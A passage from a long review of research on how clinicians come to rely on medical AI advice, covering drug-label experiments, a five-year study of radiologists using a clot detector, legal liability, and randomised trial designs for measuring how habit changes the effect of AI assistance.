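| 1, high sensitivity | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
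| 1, low sensitivity | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 |

In the first experiment, more patients recovered in the high-sensitivity group, as the AI had implied. The physicians had caused this difference by treating more of those patients. Anyone who checked the AI by comparing total recoveries would have concluded it was right.

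In the second experiment, the same number of patients recovered in each group. But the physician saw about 16 recoveries after treatment in the high-sensitivity group and only eight in the other, though all of these patients would have recovered without treatment. In the high-sensitivity group, she also had only six or seven untreated patients for comparison, and a physician who treated everyone had none.

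Treatment choices and beliefs can therefore reinforce each other. Physicians who treated more of the low-sensitivity patients also rated the drug as more effective for them, with correlations of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. The correlations don't establish whether frequent use raised their opinion of the drug or a good opinion led them to use it more.

The label can also affect judgement when treatment is nearly equal. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) used a similar task with lay people and did not attribute the labels to an AI. In its first experiment, with 99 internet users, those with a generous drug budget treated both groups of patients at similar rates but still rated the drug as significantly less effective for patients with the low-sensitivity label. A physician who treated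 both groups equally would get better evidence, but the label might still affect how she judged it.

A colleague who reviewed the same cases might make the same mistake. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who chose whom to treat and people who only watched the resulting cases developed a similar illusion.

### How strong the contrary evidence was

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. That evidence was much weaker against the labels than against the drug.

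In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the difference between the two recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The physicians' ratings for the two groups differed by 18.5 points. A physician who began with reasonable confidence in the AI could have seen equal recovery rates and still suspected a difference of that size.

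The physicians' judgments are harder to excuse in the second experiment. If the drug's rating of 47 for the low-sensitivity group had been accurate, only about 23% of untreated patients in that group, or four out of 19, should have recovered. The average physician saw 13 recover, a difference too large to attribute to the small number of patients.

The experiments also do not show how much the physicians learned. The researchers asked for ratings only at the end, so nobody knows what the physicians expected at the start. A physician who first expected 80 and 20 for the two groups and finished at 68 and 47 would have corrected much of her belief about the difference. Adding one group of physicians who saw no labels and another who saw correct ones would have helped separate the effect of the labels from that of the patients' outcomes.

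Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable for physicians who knew nothing about the disease, since physicians are trained to respect established classifications. But they argue that the ratings should still have reflected the outcomes.

The setting limits the results further. The physicians were recruited through Prolific, an online platform, and reported their own profession, though the researchers asked about it a second time as a check. Physicians in practice would also have a patient's medical history, test results and knowledge of similar drugs, any of which might reveal that a label was wrong. But they would wait longer for outcomes and never see some of them. They would also often treat sicker patients first, which makes treated and untreated patients hard to compare.

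### Outcomes are not verdicts on the AI

In the CAJA game and in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned from immediate feedback on whether the AI had been right. People relied heavily on the chatbots at first, and relied on them less only when they had evidence of mistakes.

The physicians got feedback just as quickly, but they learned only whether the patient had recovered, not whether the label was correct. If a patient with the low-sensitivity label recovers after treatment, that doesn't prove the AI wrong, because the label only means that recovery is less likely. To test the labels, a physician has to keep four recovery rates in mind, one with the drug and one without it for each label, and compare them over dozens of patients.

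*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* makes the general point that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Clinicians are therefore more likely to correct their understanding of an AI just by using it when individual cases reveal its mistakes, as when a biopsy contradicts its diagnosis. They are less likely to do so when the AI predicts risk or response to treatment, because its errors then show up only as a pattern across many patients. If clinicians come to agree with such an AI more over years of use, their patients' outcomes may have had little influence on that change.

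More cases would help only if they included enough untreated patients. Matute and colleagues describe a computer simulation in which a simple learning model's estimate of an ineffective treatment's benefit eventually falls to zero, but falls most slowly when treatment and recovery are both common. They also report that people still showed the illusion that the treatment worked after 100 cases.

In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas and colleagues offered some lay participants up to £2, on top of a £1 fee, for correctly judging a drug that did nothing. The bonus made no significant difference to their accuracy either, whether they heard about it before or after seeing the patients.

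In a further experiment with 200 people, the researchers told half of them to find out whether the drug worked by comparing recovery with and without it, and the other half to heal as many patients as possible. The first group treated fewer patients and gave lower ratings, though the instruction explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The instruction changed both their goal and their knowledge, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

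A physician can't easily follow that advice, because she would have to withhold a drug that may work. In the first experiment with physicians, going untreated lowered each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. A hospital could instead pool many physicians' records and compare treated and untreated patients who were given the same label. But if physicians choose whom to treat, the two groups may differ in other ways, so a randomised trial would be more reliable.

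### Warnings and the errors people pick up from an AI

People can also learn an AI's mistakes by using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated diagnostic task kept making its errors after its advice stopped. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that repeated interaction with biased AI systems made people more biased in a range of other tasks.

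In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with 616 non-experts to see whether a warning could prevent this. Participants judged whether each pictured sample of invented tissue showed a disease, based on whether most of its cells were dark or light. They classified 60 samples with an AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, always on the same kind of sample. The table shows how often participants misclassified that kind.

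| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
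| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

Participants who were warned made fewer errors in all three experiments, but only the second gives clear evidence that the warning worked. In the first, the only significant difference was that the group told about the 20% error rate made fewer errors than the group told nothing during the second half of the AI's advice. Results did not differ significantly between the two ways of stating the same accuracy, so there is little support for Vicente and Matute's suggestion that developers should emphasise the error rate.

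In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. After it was turned off, only the group without a warning did significantly worse than people who had never had AI advice. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The uninformed group in the first experiment estimated that 22% of the AI's advice was wrong. This was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, but the uninformed group still followed wrong advice most often. Knowing roughly how often the AI erred did not prevent this, even though participants could have spotted each error by looking at the picture.

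Clinicians may also come to make decisions the way an AI does. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Nobody has tested these warnings on physicians in the drug task. Vinas and colleagues think that physicians might have paid more attention to the outcomes if they had known that the AI was experimental. But a physician could not detect the mistake from any single patient. She would have to compare treated with untreated patients, and a warning that the labels could be wrong would not tell her to do that.

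## Five years of radiologists reading scans with the same AI

The physicians who judged the invented drug used the AI for only one session. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis studied radiologists in an American hospital system that had used one AI tool for up to five years. Their January 2026 paper covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced the tool one after another between August 2019 and July 2022.

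All the scans were for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. To find a clot, hospital staff inject a dye that makes blood vessels look white on a CT scan, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps in the white.

These totals overstate the AI part of the study. Almost half of the scans predate the tool, and the researchers had the AI's output for 53,880 of the rest. Only 187 of the radiologists worked at a site after it introduced the AI. They read such scans in about 20 separate months on average, although the hospitals had the AI for up to five years.

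### What the radiologist sees

When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert. The alert previews the most suspicious cross-section, with a heatmap over the suspected clot. When the AI detects nothing, the scan keeps its place in the queue and has a grey indicator.

For the median radiologist, 99.7% of the AI's alerts arrived after the case was open. Many radiologists may therefore have started to form a view before they saw the AI's, but nobody recorded those initial views. The researchers had only the diagnosis in the final report, so they could not measure over-reliance in the strict sense.

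### High agreement without any influence

On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. The paper concludes that radiologists accept negative findings more readily. The counts in the table, calculated from the paper's percentages, suggest a simpler explanation.

| AI's finding | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
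| Clot | about 4,810 scans | about 940 scans |
| No clot | about 850 scans | about 47,290 scans |

Radiologists overruled the AI on 940 scans it had flagged and on a similar number, 850, that it had not. The first number is a much larger percentage of its group because the AI flagged only 10.7% of scans.

Agreement can be this high even when radiologists never see the AI's findings. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI clot detector on 3,316 old scans from a Dutch academic hospital. The radiologists had written their reports without AI, yet their diagnoses matched about 91% of the detector's positive findings and 99% of its negative ones. The American figures therefore don't show how much the AI influenced the radiologists.

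### From 30% to 12%

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout the five years, they diagnosed clots in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had not flagged.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have gradually stopped checking them. The rejection rate cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags are correct. A perfect reader rejects only the 15 false alarms. Another reader rejects 15 real clots and accepts all 15 false alarms. Both have a rejection rate of 15%, but the second is wrong about 30 of the 100 flagged scans.

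The same problem affects a falling rate. The next table shows one invented first year and two possible second years, again with 85 of every 100 flags correct.

| Year and reading | False alarms rejected, out of 15 | Real clots rejected, out of 85 | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, 30 flags rejected | 15 | 15 | 85 |
| Second year, better knowledge | 12 | 0 | 97 |
| Second year, growing deference | 6 | 6 | 85 |

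Radiologists who know the AI better stop rejecting real clots and still catch most of the false alarms. Those who become more deferential reject fewer flags, both correct and false, and are no better at telling them apart. Deference still helps some patients in this example, because radiologists miss six clots instead of 15. But nine patients now receive a false diagnosis of a clot, and probably a blood thinner that can cause bleeding.

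Nobody can say whether 12% is too high or too low without knowing how many of the flags were right. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues found that 99.7% of their tool's flags were correct. They also cite a French study of the same algorithm, whose results imply that only about 80% were. The American tool may have been a different one, but either set of error rates can be applied to a hospital where 10% of scans show a clot:

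- **Dutch error rates:** about 99% of flags would be right. Radiologists who rejected 30% of them would have dismissed many real clots, and the fall to 12% would be a large improvement.
- **French error rates:** about 71% of flags would be right. A perfect reader would reject 29%, almost exactly the first-year rate, and radiologists who rejected only 12% would be accepting at least 17 false alarms in every 100 flags.

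### Other changes in the same years

Changes to the tool could also have lowered the rate, even if the radiologists judged scans as they always had. The developer improved the interface during the study, including its links to the queue and the image viewer. A clearer preview might convince a radiologist that a clot was real when she would otherwise have dismissed it. The paper reports that the tool's core functions stayed the same, but it gives no yearly accuracy figures. If an update had removed false alarms, radiologists would have had fewer flags to reject.

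The patients changed too. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the AI to 75% after it, and the first year included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The rise in emergency scans probably doesn't explain the fall in rejection, which was much the same among emergency scans alone. Other changes in the patients could still have contributed. For example, a shift towards larger clots would reduce disagreement, because a large clot in a main artery is easier to confirm than a tiny one at the edge of the lung.

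The group of radiologists also changed, with only 107 of the 389 reading scans both before and after the AI arrived. If sceptical radiologists left and more trusting ones joined, the average would fall even if no individual had changed their mind. The yearly figure is also a simple average across sites, so a site with 2,625 scans counts as much as one with 47,175. The paper appears to count years from the first rollout in 2019 for every site. If so, sites that joined later entered the average partway through.

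Both main interpretations assume that using the tool changes the radiologist, so heavy users should differ from light ones, but their rejection rates were similar. The busiest quarter of radiologists rejected 16.3% of positive findings. They read a median of 982 scans with the AI, which would have included about 105 flags. The next-to-lowest quarter, who read far fewer scans, rejected 14.7%. However, this compares different people over the whole period, and a heavy user's rate combines her first months with her later ones.

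### Data that could separate the readings

To tell whether radiologists were learning or deferring to the AI, researchers would need the true diagnosis for a sample of flagged scans from each year, including scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. They could then follow the same radiologists and count how many real clots they rejected and how many false alarms they accepted. Radiologists who were learning would reject fewer real clots over time without accepting more false alarms, while those who were deferring would accept more false alarms.

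Another American study covered more than 32,000 scans, on which the AI and radiologists agreed 97.8% of the time, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. Expert reviewers then judged the disagreements. When the AI had flagged a clot and the radiologist had not, the reviewers sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases, according to the medical news site DOTmed.

The Dutch reviewers found nearly the opposite. Of roughly 62 flags that did not match the radiologist's report, 60 were real clots, most of them in the smallest arteries. One likely reason is that the Dutch radiologists never saw the flags and had overlooked these clots, while the Americans had the AI's findings when they made their diagnoses. Radiologists who look again at a flagged spot and still reject it may usually be right. The two studies also differed in their patients and reviewers, so this is only a plausible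 explanation.

However, reviewing disagreements cannot reveal deference, because a radiologist who accepts the AI's false alarm agrees with it. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues counted every agreement between radiologist and AI as correct, which did little harm in a study where the radiologists worked without AI. In a hospital where radiologists see the AI's flags, the same shortcut would hide the cases in which the AI had misled them.

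A full set of true diagnoses would show whether the radiologists' decisions improved, but it would not isolate the habituation effect, because nobody assigned radiologists at random to use the AI for longer or shorter periods.

### How much radiologists differed

Some radiologists still overruled the AI often in the fifth year. The median radiologist rejected none of its positive findings, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues treat this as a lasting difference in how people work with AI.

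The differences between radiologists are probably partly due to chance, because many radiologists saw very few flags. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting a flag and saw four in a year, about half would reject none and roughly one in eight would reject at least two. So even identical radiologists would produce a pattern close to the one in the paper. To find out how much radiologists really differ, researchers would have to allow for how many flags each one saw.

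Experience, measured in years since medical school, did not predict who rejected flags. Women rejected 11.6% of positive findings and men 18.0% (p = 0.037), but the researchers tested several characteristics, and with that many tests a result this strong turns up fairly often by chance.

Comparing day and night gives a rough test of whether tired radiologists go along with the AI more often. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of its flags during the day and 15.4% at night, but the difference was not statistically significant.

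### Hovering over the alert

The software also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the alert's preview image before signing the report. The researchers called this "engagement" and divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often each radiologist did it.

| Group | Alerts hovered over | AI-positive findings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest engagement | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Second | 17.8% | 12.3% |
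| Third | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Highest engagement | 44.5% | 19.2% |

Agreement with the AI was therefore highest at moderate engagement. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the lowest group bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the highest group examined the AI's evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. The researchers call the third group's level of engagement a possible "sweet spot".

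That phrase implies agreement is good. If many flags were false alarms, the third group may have been the most misled. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a radiologist who already doubts a flag has more reason to look at the preview.

Hovering is also a crude measure of attention. The software logged every hover as one minute, so the data don't show whether a radiologist glanced at the preview or studied it. A radiologist can also check the flagged artery on the full scan without touching the preview. The number of alerts is puzzling too, because radiologists received an average of 702 each, or about 104,000 in all, but the AI flagged only about 5,700 of the scans with recorded output. The total presumably includes repeated alerts or alerts about other things.

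### Second scans and deaths

The researchers had no verified diagnoses, so they looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had AI output, 1,375 were scanned again in that time. The radiologist and the AI had disagreed on very few of these patients' first scans. Going by the paper's percentages, the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag in about 26 patients and found a clot the AI hadn't flagged in about 48.

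On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 17 of the 26 cases (65%) and that there was a clot in eight (31%). This is weak evidence that most rejections were right and some were wrong. But a clot can form between scans, and a small one can dissolve. Patients who return within a month are also unusual, often because they are still ill.

In 26 of the 48 cases (54%), the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan. This is only weak evidence that the radiologists had been wrong about the first scan, because treatment is meant to get rid of clots. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot at first, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans.

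The share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.34% before the AI was introduced to 5.13% afterward, although the paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. This rise of 0.79 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Mortality rose by 0.67 points at 90 days and barely changed at one year.

This doesn't mean that the AI caused any deaths. More patients came through emergency departments, and the later period included the pandemic. Mortality is also too insensitive a measure to judge the change in rejections. An 18-point fall in the rejection rate affects 18% of the 10.7% of scans that the AI flags, or about 1.9% of all scans. If half of those scans showed real clots and treatment saved one patient in five, 30-day mortality would fall by only about 0.2 points. The other changes in these years could easily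 hide an effect of that size.

### Lawsuits as a reason to agree

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention a third explanation for the fall, which is that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability. Most laboratory studies leave this out because their patients are invented and participants can't be sued for mistakes.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, describes research on how large the legal risk might be. The study appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

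The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. In the brain case, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants sided with the patient just over 56% of the time when AI was not mentioned, and half the time when the AI had also missed the bleed. Bettelheim reports that when the AI had found the abnormality, the figure was 72.9% in the brain case and 78.7% in the lung case.

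Participants were more lenient toward radiologists when they were told about the AI's errors. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were also more lenient toward radiologists who had disagreed with it.

A radiologist who knows about this risk could defer to the AI more often even if her mental model of it and her trust in it stay the same. Suppose that, like the median radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment, she considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, and so reports a clot when she thinks its probability is above one in three. If fear of a lawsuit makes missing a flagged clot three times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold for flagged scans falls to one in four. She will now report a clot that she considers 30% likely if the AI has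 flagged the scan.

The mock trials tested only one kind of mistake. They did not include a case in which a radiologist accepted a false alarm and the patient then bled from an unnecessary blood thinner. If jurors punished that mistake as harshly, radiologists would have less legal reason to defer to the AI. Participants also only read a summary, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors.

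A small experiment suggests that radiologists are influenced by whether the AI's result is kept on file. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times, at least a month apart, and analysed five radiologists' results. The AI's results were fake, and eight were deliberate false alarms. Without AI, the radiologists ordered an unnecessary follow-up scan in 51.4% of those eight cases. When they saw the false alarms, they ordered one in 80.5% of cases if told that the hospital would delete the AI's result, and in 86.0% if told that it would keep the result.

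The 5.5-point difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to about two decisions out of 40. The false alarms had a far larger effect, even when the radiologists believed no record would remain. Fear of a record would therefore explain only a little of the over-reliance in this experiment, though the radiologists knew no patient could sue them.

Doctors elsewhere may face similar judgements. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted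 or rejected its advice. Participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 (least reasonable) to 7.

| Dose the patient received | American rating when the AI had recommended it | American rating when the doctor had overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points lower for overruling the AI. German physicians also gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice. The differences were modest, and every average was on the reasonable side of the scale.

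Legal risk explains a steady level of deference better than a sudden fall in rejections, because radiologists could already be sued in 2019 for overruling a correct flag. Liability could account for the drop from 30% to 12% only if radiologists became more aware of the risk during those two years, or if their hospitals put more pressure on them to agree with the AI. A yearly survey of the radiologists at each site could have tested both possibilities.

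## Trial designs that separate first use from habit

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. Of these trials, 149 were medical. Some participants in every trial used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. That count may be slightly off, because the AI research tool Elicit found and classified the papers, and Wang then corrected its output by hand, including its classification of repeated use in 36 trials.

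When researchers calculate only one average effect, they cannot tell whether clinicians became more deferential as they used the AI. They also cannot rule out other causes for a trend, such as clinicians in the embolism study rejecting AI findings less often over time. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that together describe how an AI's influence changes with use, and they propose a trial design that can measure all four.

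### Four effects

Suppose researchers measure clinicians' accuracy in the sixth month of a trial. Let Y(past, present) be a group's average accuracy that month, where 1 means with AI and 0 means without. Y(0, 1) is the average accuracy of clinicians who worked without AI for five months and get it for the first time in the sixth.

| Effect | Formula | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | Always assisted against never assisted |
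| Immediate (δ) | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | First use against no use |
| Habituation (Δ) | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | Long use against first use |
| Skilling (λ) | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | Assistance withdrawn after long use against never having had it |

Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels Y(0, 1) and leaves the global effect:

τ = δ + Δ

Suppose that in month six, clinicians who have never had the AI are right 70% of the time, first-time users 75%, and those who have had it from the start 67%. The immediate effect is +5 percentage points and the habituation effect is −8, so the global effect is −3. The AI helps first-time users, but clinicians who have had it for six months do worse than those who never had it.

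An intervention can have a large effect on first exposure and little or none later. The idea of this habituation effect comes from work on repeated interventions in general. Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, give the example of people who gradually start to ignore a promotional campaign's repeated mailings.

### Reading the signs

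Two hospitals could each find that an AI raises accuracy by 2 points overall. In one, the immediate effect is −4 and the habituation effect is +6, so clinicians use the AI badly at first but learn to use it well. In the other, the effects are +8 and −6, so most of the initial benefit disappears. The global effect alone would give both hospitals the same reason to keep the AI, but they need to do different things next.

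When the AI is harmful at first but improves with use, Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic practice sessions before clinicians use it on patients, or a simpler interface that takes less time to learn. When an initial benefit fades, they suggest regular retraining, or showing advice only in cases where it is likely to help. The benefit may fade because clinicians have stopped questioning the AI, or because they have become annoyed with it and started to ignore good advice, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them to find out why.

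The four effects also help to explain a trend over time:

Change in global effect since the start = change in immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose the global effect falls from +5 points in month one to −3 in month six. If clinicians who first receive the AI in month six still gain 5 points, the whole fall comes from habit. If they lose 3 points, the whole fall must have another cause, such as a different mix of patients or a shortage of staff. Researchers can make this comparison only if some clinicians wait until month six to start.

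### Randomising clinicians or decisions

In 189 of the 274 trials, researchers randomised people. The simplest design gives some clinicians the AI for the whole trial and the others no AI. This measures the global effect without bias, but because no clinician starts or stops using the AI partway through, it cannot separate first use from habit or show what happens when the AI is taken away.

In another 52 trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, as in the Spanish study of simulated consultations, so each clinician saw the AI's advice on some cases and not on others. This design is popular partly because differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out when each one works both with and without the AI. However, it assumes that having the AI on one case does not affect how a clinician decides the next. If it does, the assisted decisions come from clinicians who have only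 partly formed a habit, and the unassisted decisions no longer show what would happen in a hospital without the AI, because the clinicians making them have already used it.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows how the bias arises with an example of two judges who receive a computer's risk scores. When a judge disagrees with the score, she might follow it 30% of the time if she is new to it and 70% of the time if she has seen it on every past case. If this rate rises steadily with exposure and she sees the score on half of her cases, she will follow it about 50% of the time. A trial that randomises cases would therefore underestimate how much the score would change her decisions if the court adopted it fully. Giving one judge the score on every case and the other on none would avoid this, though a real trial would need many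 judges to average out their differences.

The trial can also overestimate the effect of full adoption. If a judge can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, she may respond less to each one as she sees more of them. A hospital team with a limited number of intensive-care beds could react similarly.

Such effects are hard to check for after the trial. In an American trial of risk scores, a single judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases, and the researchers found no significant sign that one case affected another. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected this kind of habit, because it reshuffled the order of the cases but the judge still saw the score on half of them in every version.

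### Automation bias, alert fatigue and calibration

Wang and Baiocchi work out the bias for three simplified ways behaviour could change. The table applies their formulas to an invented long trial in which clinicians make a yes-or-no decision in each case and see the AI's advice on half of their cases. The AI is right 80% of the time.

In every row, first use of the AI makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to give its answer, whether it is right or wrong. This raises their accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 when it is wrong. The AI is right in 80% of cases, so the immediate effect on accuracy is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 points. The rows differ in the further effect of long use.

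| Change with long use | Effect of habit when the AI is right | Effect of habit when the AI is wrong | Habituation effect | Global effect | Estimate from randomising decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | +20 | −20 | +12 | +18 | +12 |
| Growing alert fatigue | −4 | +4 | −2.4 | +3.6 | +4.8 |
| Improving calibration | +20 | +20 | +20 | +26 | +16 |

If automation bias is growing, clinicians agree with the AI more over time, whether or not it is right. If alert fatigue is growing, they agree less after each mistake they see, so a more accurate AI causes less fatigue. If calibration is improving, they follow more of the AI's right advice and less of its wrong advice.

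Randomising decisions gives the wrong global effect in every row because it captures only half of the habituation effect. In these models, a long trial that shows the AI's advice on a share p of cases estimates:

δ + p × Δ

In the earlier example of +5 and −8, showing the advice on half of the cases would give an estimate of 5 − 4 = +1 if this halved the effect of habit. Researchers would conclude that the AI slightly improved accuracy, although full adoption would lower it by 3 points.

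The automation-bias row also shows that average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Clinicians there become 20 points less accurate when the AI is wrong, yet the habituation effect is +12 because they gain 20 points in the much more common cases where it is right. A hospital that looked only at whether the effects were positive or negative would conclude that its clinicians were getting better at using the AI.

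This result depends partly on the model's simplifying assumption that unaided clinicians agree with the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. Such clinicians cannot be more accurate than an AI that is right more than half the time, so following it more always helps them on average. But a specialist who is right 90% of the time would lose accuracy if she came to accept every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time. The alert-fatigue model also assumes that clinicians learn whether the AI was right before their next decision, which is often untrue in medicine.

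To find out whether habit makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice, researchers can calculate the habituation effect separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. They need the correct diagnosis for each case, and they must also run the AI on unassisted cases, without showing clinicians its output, to know what it would have advised. An accurate AI gives few wrong answers, so the estimate for those cases would be imprecise unless researchers planted errors, which they could do only in an experiment without real patients.

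Wang and Baiocchi suggest a related calculation for what they call yielding decisions, in which a clinician would disagree with the AI if working alone but follows its advice after seeing it. In the automation-bias example, yielding decisions rise from 10% of all decisions at first use to 30% after long use. The average gain per yielding decision stays at 60 points, because the AI is right in 80% of them and wrong in 20%. If clinicians were instead learning when to trust the AI, this gain would rise. The calculation works only if seeing the AI's answer never makes a clinician less likely to choose that answer. This may not hold for a clinician who has learned to distrust the AI on certain cases.

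### The stepped double wedge

Hospitals already use stepped wedge trials, in which groups start a new treatment or service at different times. Basse and colleagues worked out how to divide participants among staggered starting times to measure habituation. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" adds clinicians who stop using the AI at staggered times, and others who always or never have it.

The table shows a version with three periods. The last column divides 120 clinicians according to Wang and Baiocchi's formulas, with the results rounded.

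| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | AI | AI | AI | 22 |
| Never assisted | No AI | No AI | No AI | 27 |
| Starts in period 2 | No AI | AI | AI | 19 |
| Starts in period 3 | No AI | No AI | AI | 22 |
| Stops in period 2 | AI | No AI | No AI | 14 |
| Stops in period 3 | AI | AI | No AI | 16 |

Researchers can estimate all four effects in period 3 by subtracting one group's average from another's:

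- **Global:** always assisted minus never assisted.
- **Immediate:** starts in period 3 minus never assisted.
- **Habituation:** always assisted minus starts in period 3.
- **Skilling:** stops in period 3 minus never assisted.

In period 2, the clinicians who will stop in period 3 still count as always assisted, and those who will start in period 3 still count as never assisted. Each comparison is between clinicians working in the same period, so a change in season or patients affects both groups.

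The group sizes come from a minimax calculation, which minimises the worst-case total error of the four estimates. The never-assisted group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it. The groups that stop using assistance are the smallest because only the skilling comparison uses them after they stop.

### The cost in clinicians and precision

A trial with T periods needs at least 2T clinicians, one for each possible schedule, and the minimax version needs more. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 participants, and the median number of decisions per participant was 28. If every decision were its own period, the design would need at least 56 groups, most with one or two people. Researchers would probably have to combine many decisions into each period, and would then miss changes within it.

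Staggering the start and stop times also leaves fewer clinicians for estimating the global effect. In the example above, only 49 of the 120 contribute to that estimate in period 3. If researchers had given the AI to 60 clinicians and not to the other 60, the margin of error would be about a third smaller. The estimate of skilling in period 3 compares 16 clinicians with 27. If each of them made only one decision and clinicians were right about 75% of the time, the margin of error would be roughly 27 percentage points.

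Randomising decisions gives a more precise estimate than the double wedge, and sometimes the extra precision outweighs its bias. Wang and Baiocchi ran simulations to find how many clinicians the double wedge needs before it has the smaller total error for the global effect, counting both bias and imprecision. With growing automation bias, it needed about 175 clinicians if long use could raise agreement by up to 20 points, 833 if by up to 10, and 3,678 if by up to 5. With alert fatigue, it needed about 5,827 even when the effect of past errors was strongest. With improving calibration, it had the smaller error at every trial size they simulated when the effect of past use was strongest, and needed about 260 clinicians when that effect was half as strong.

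Most trials are too small to reach these numbers. Researchers who want only the global effect would usually do better with one of the simpler designs. The double wedge is worth using when researchers need to know how much of the effect comes from habit, because randomising decisions cannot show this without further assumptions about how people behave.

### What the design assumes

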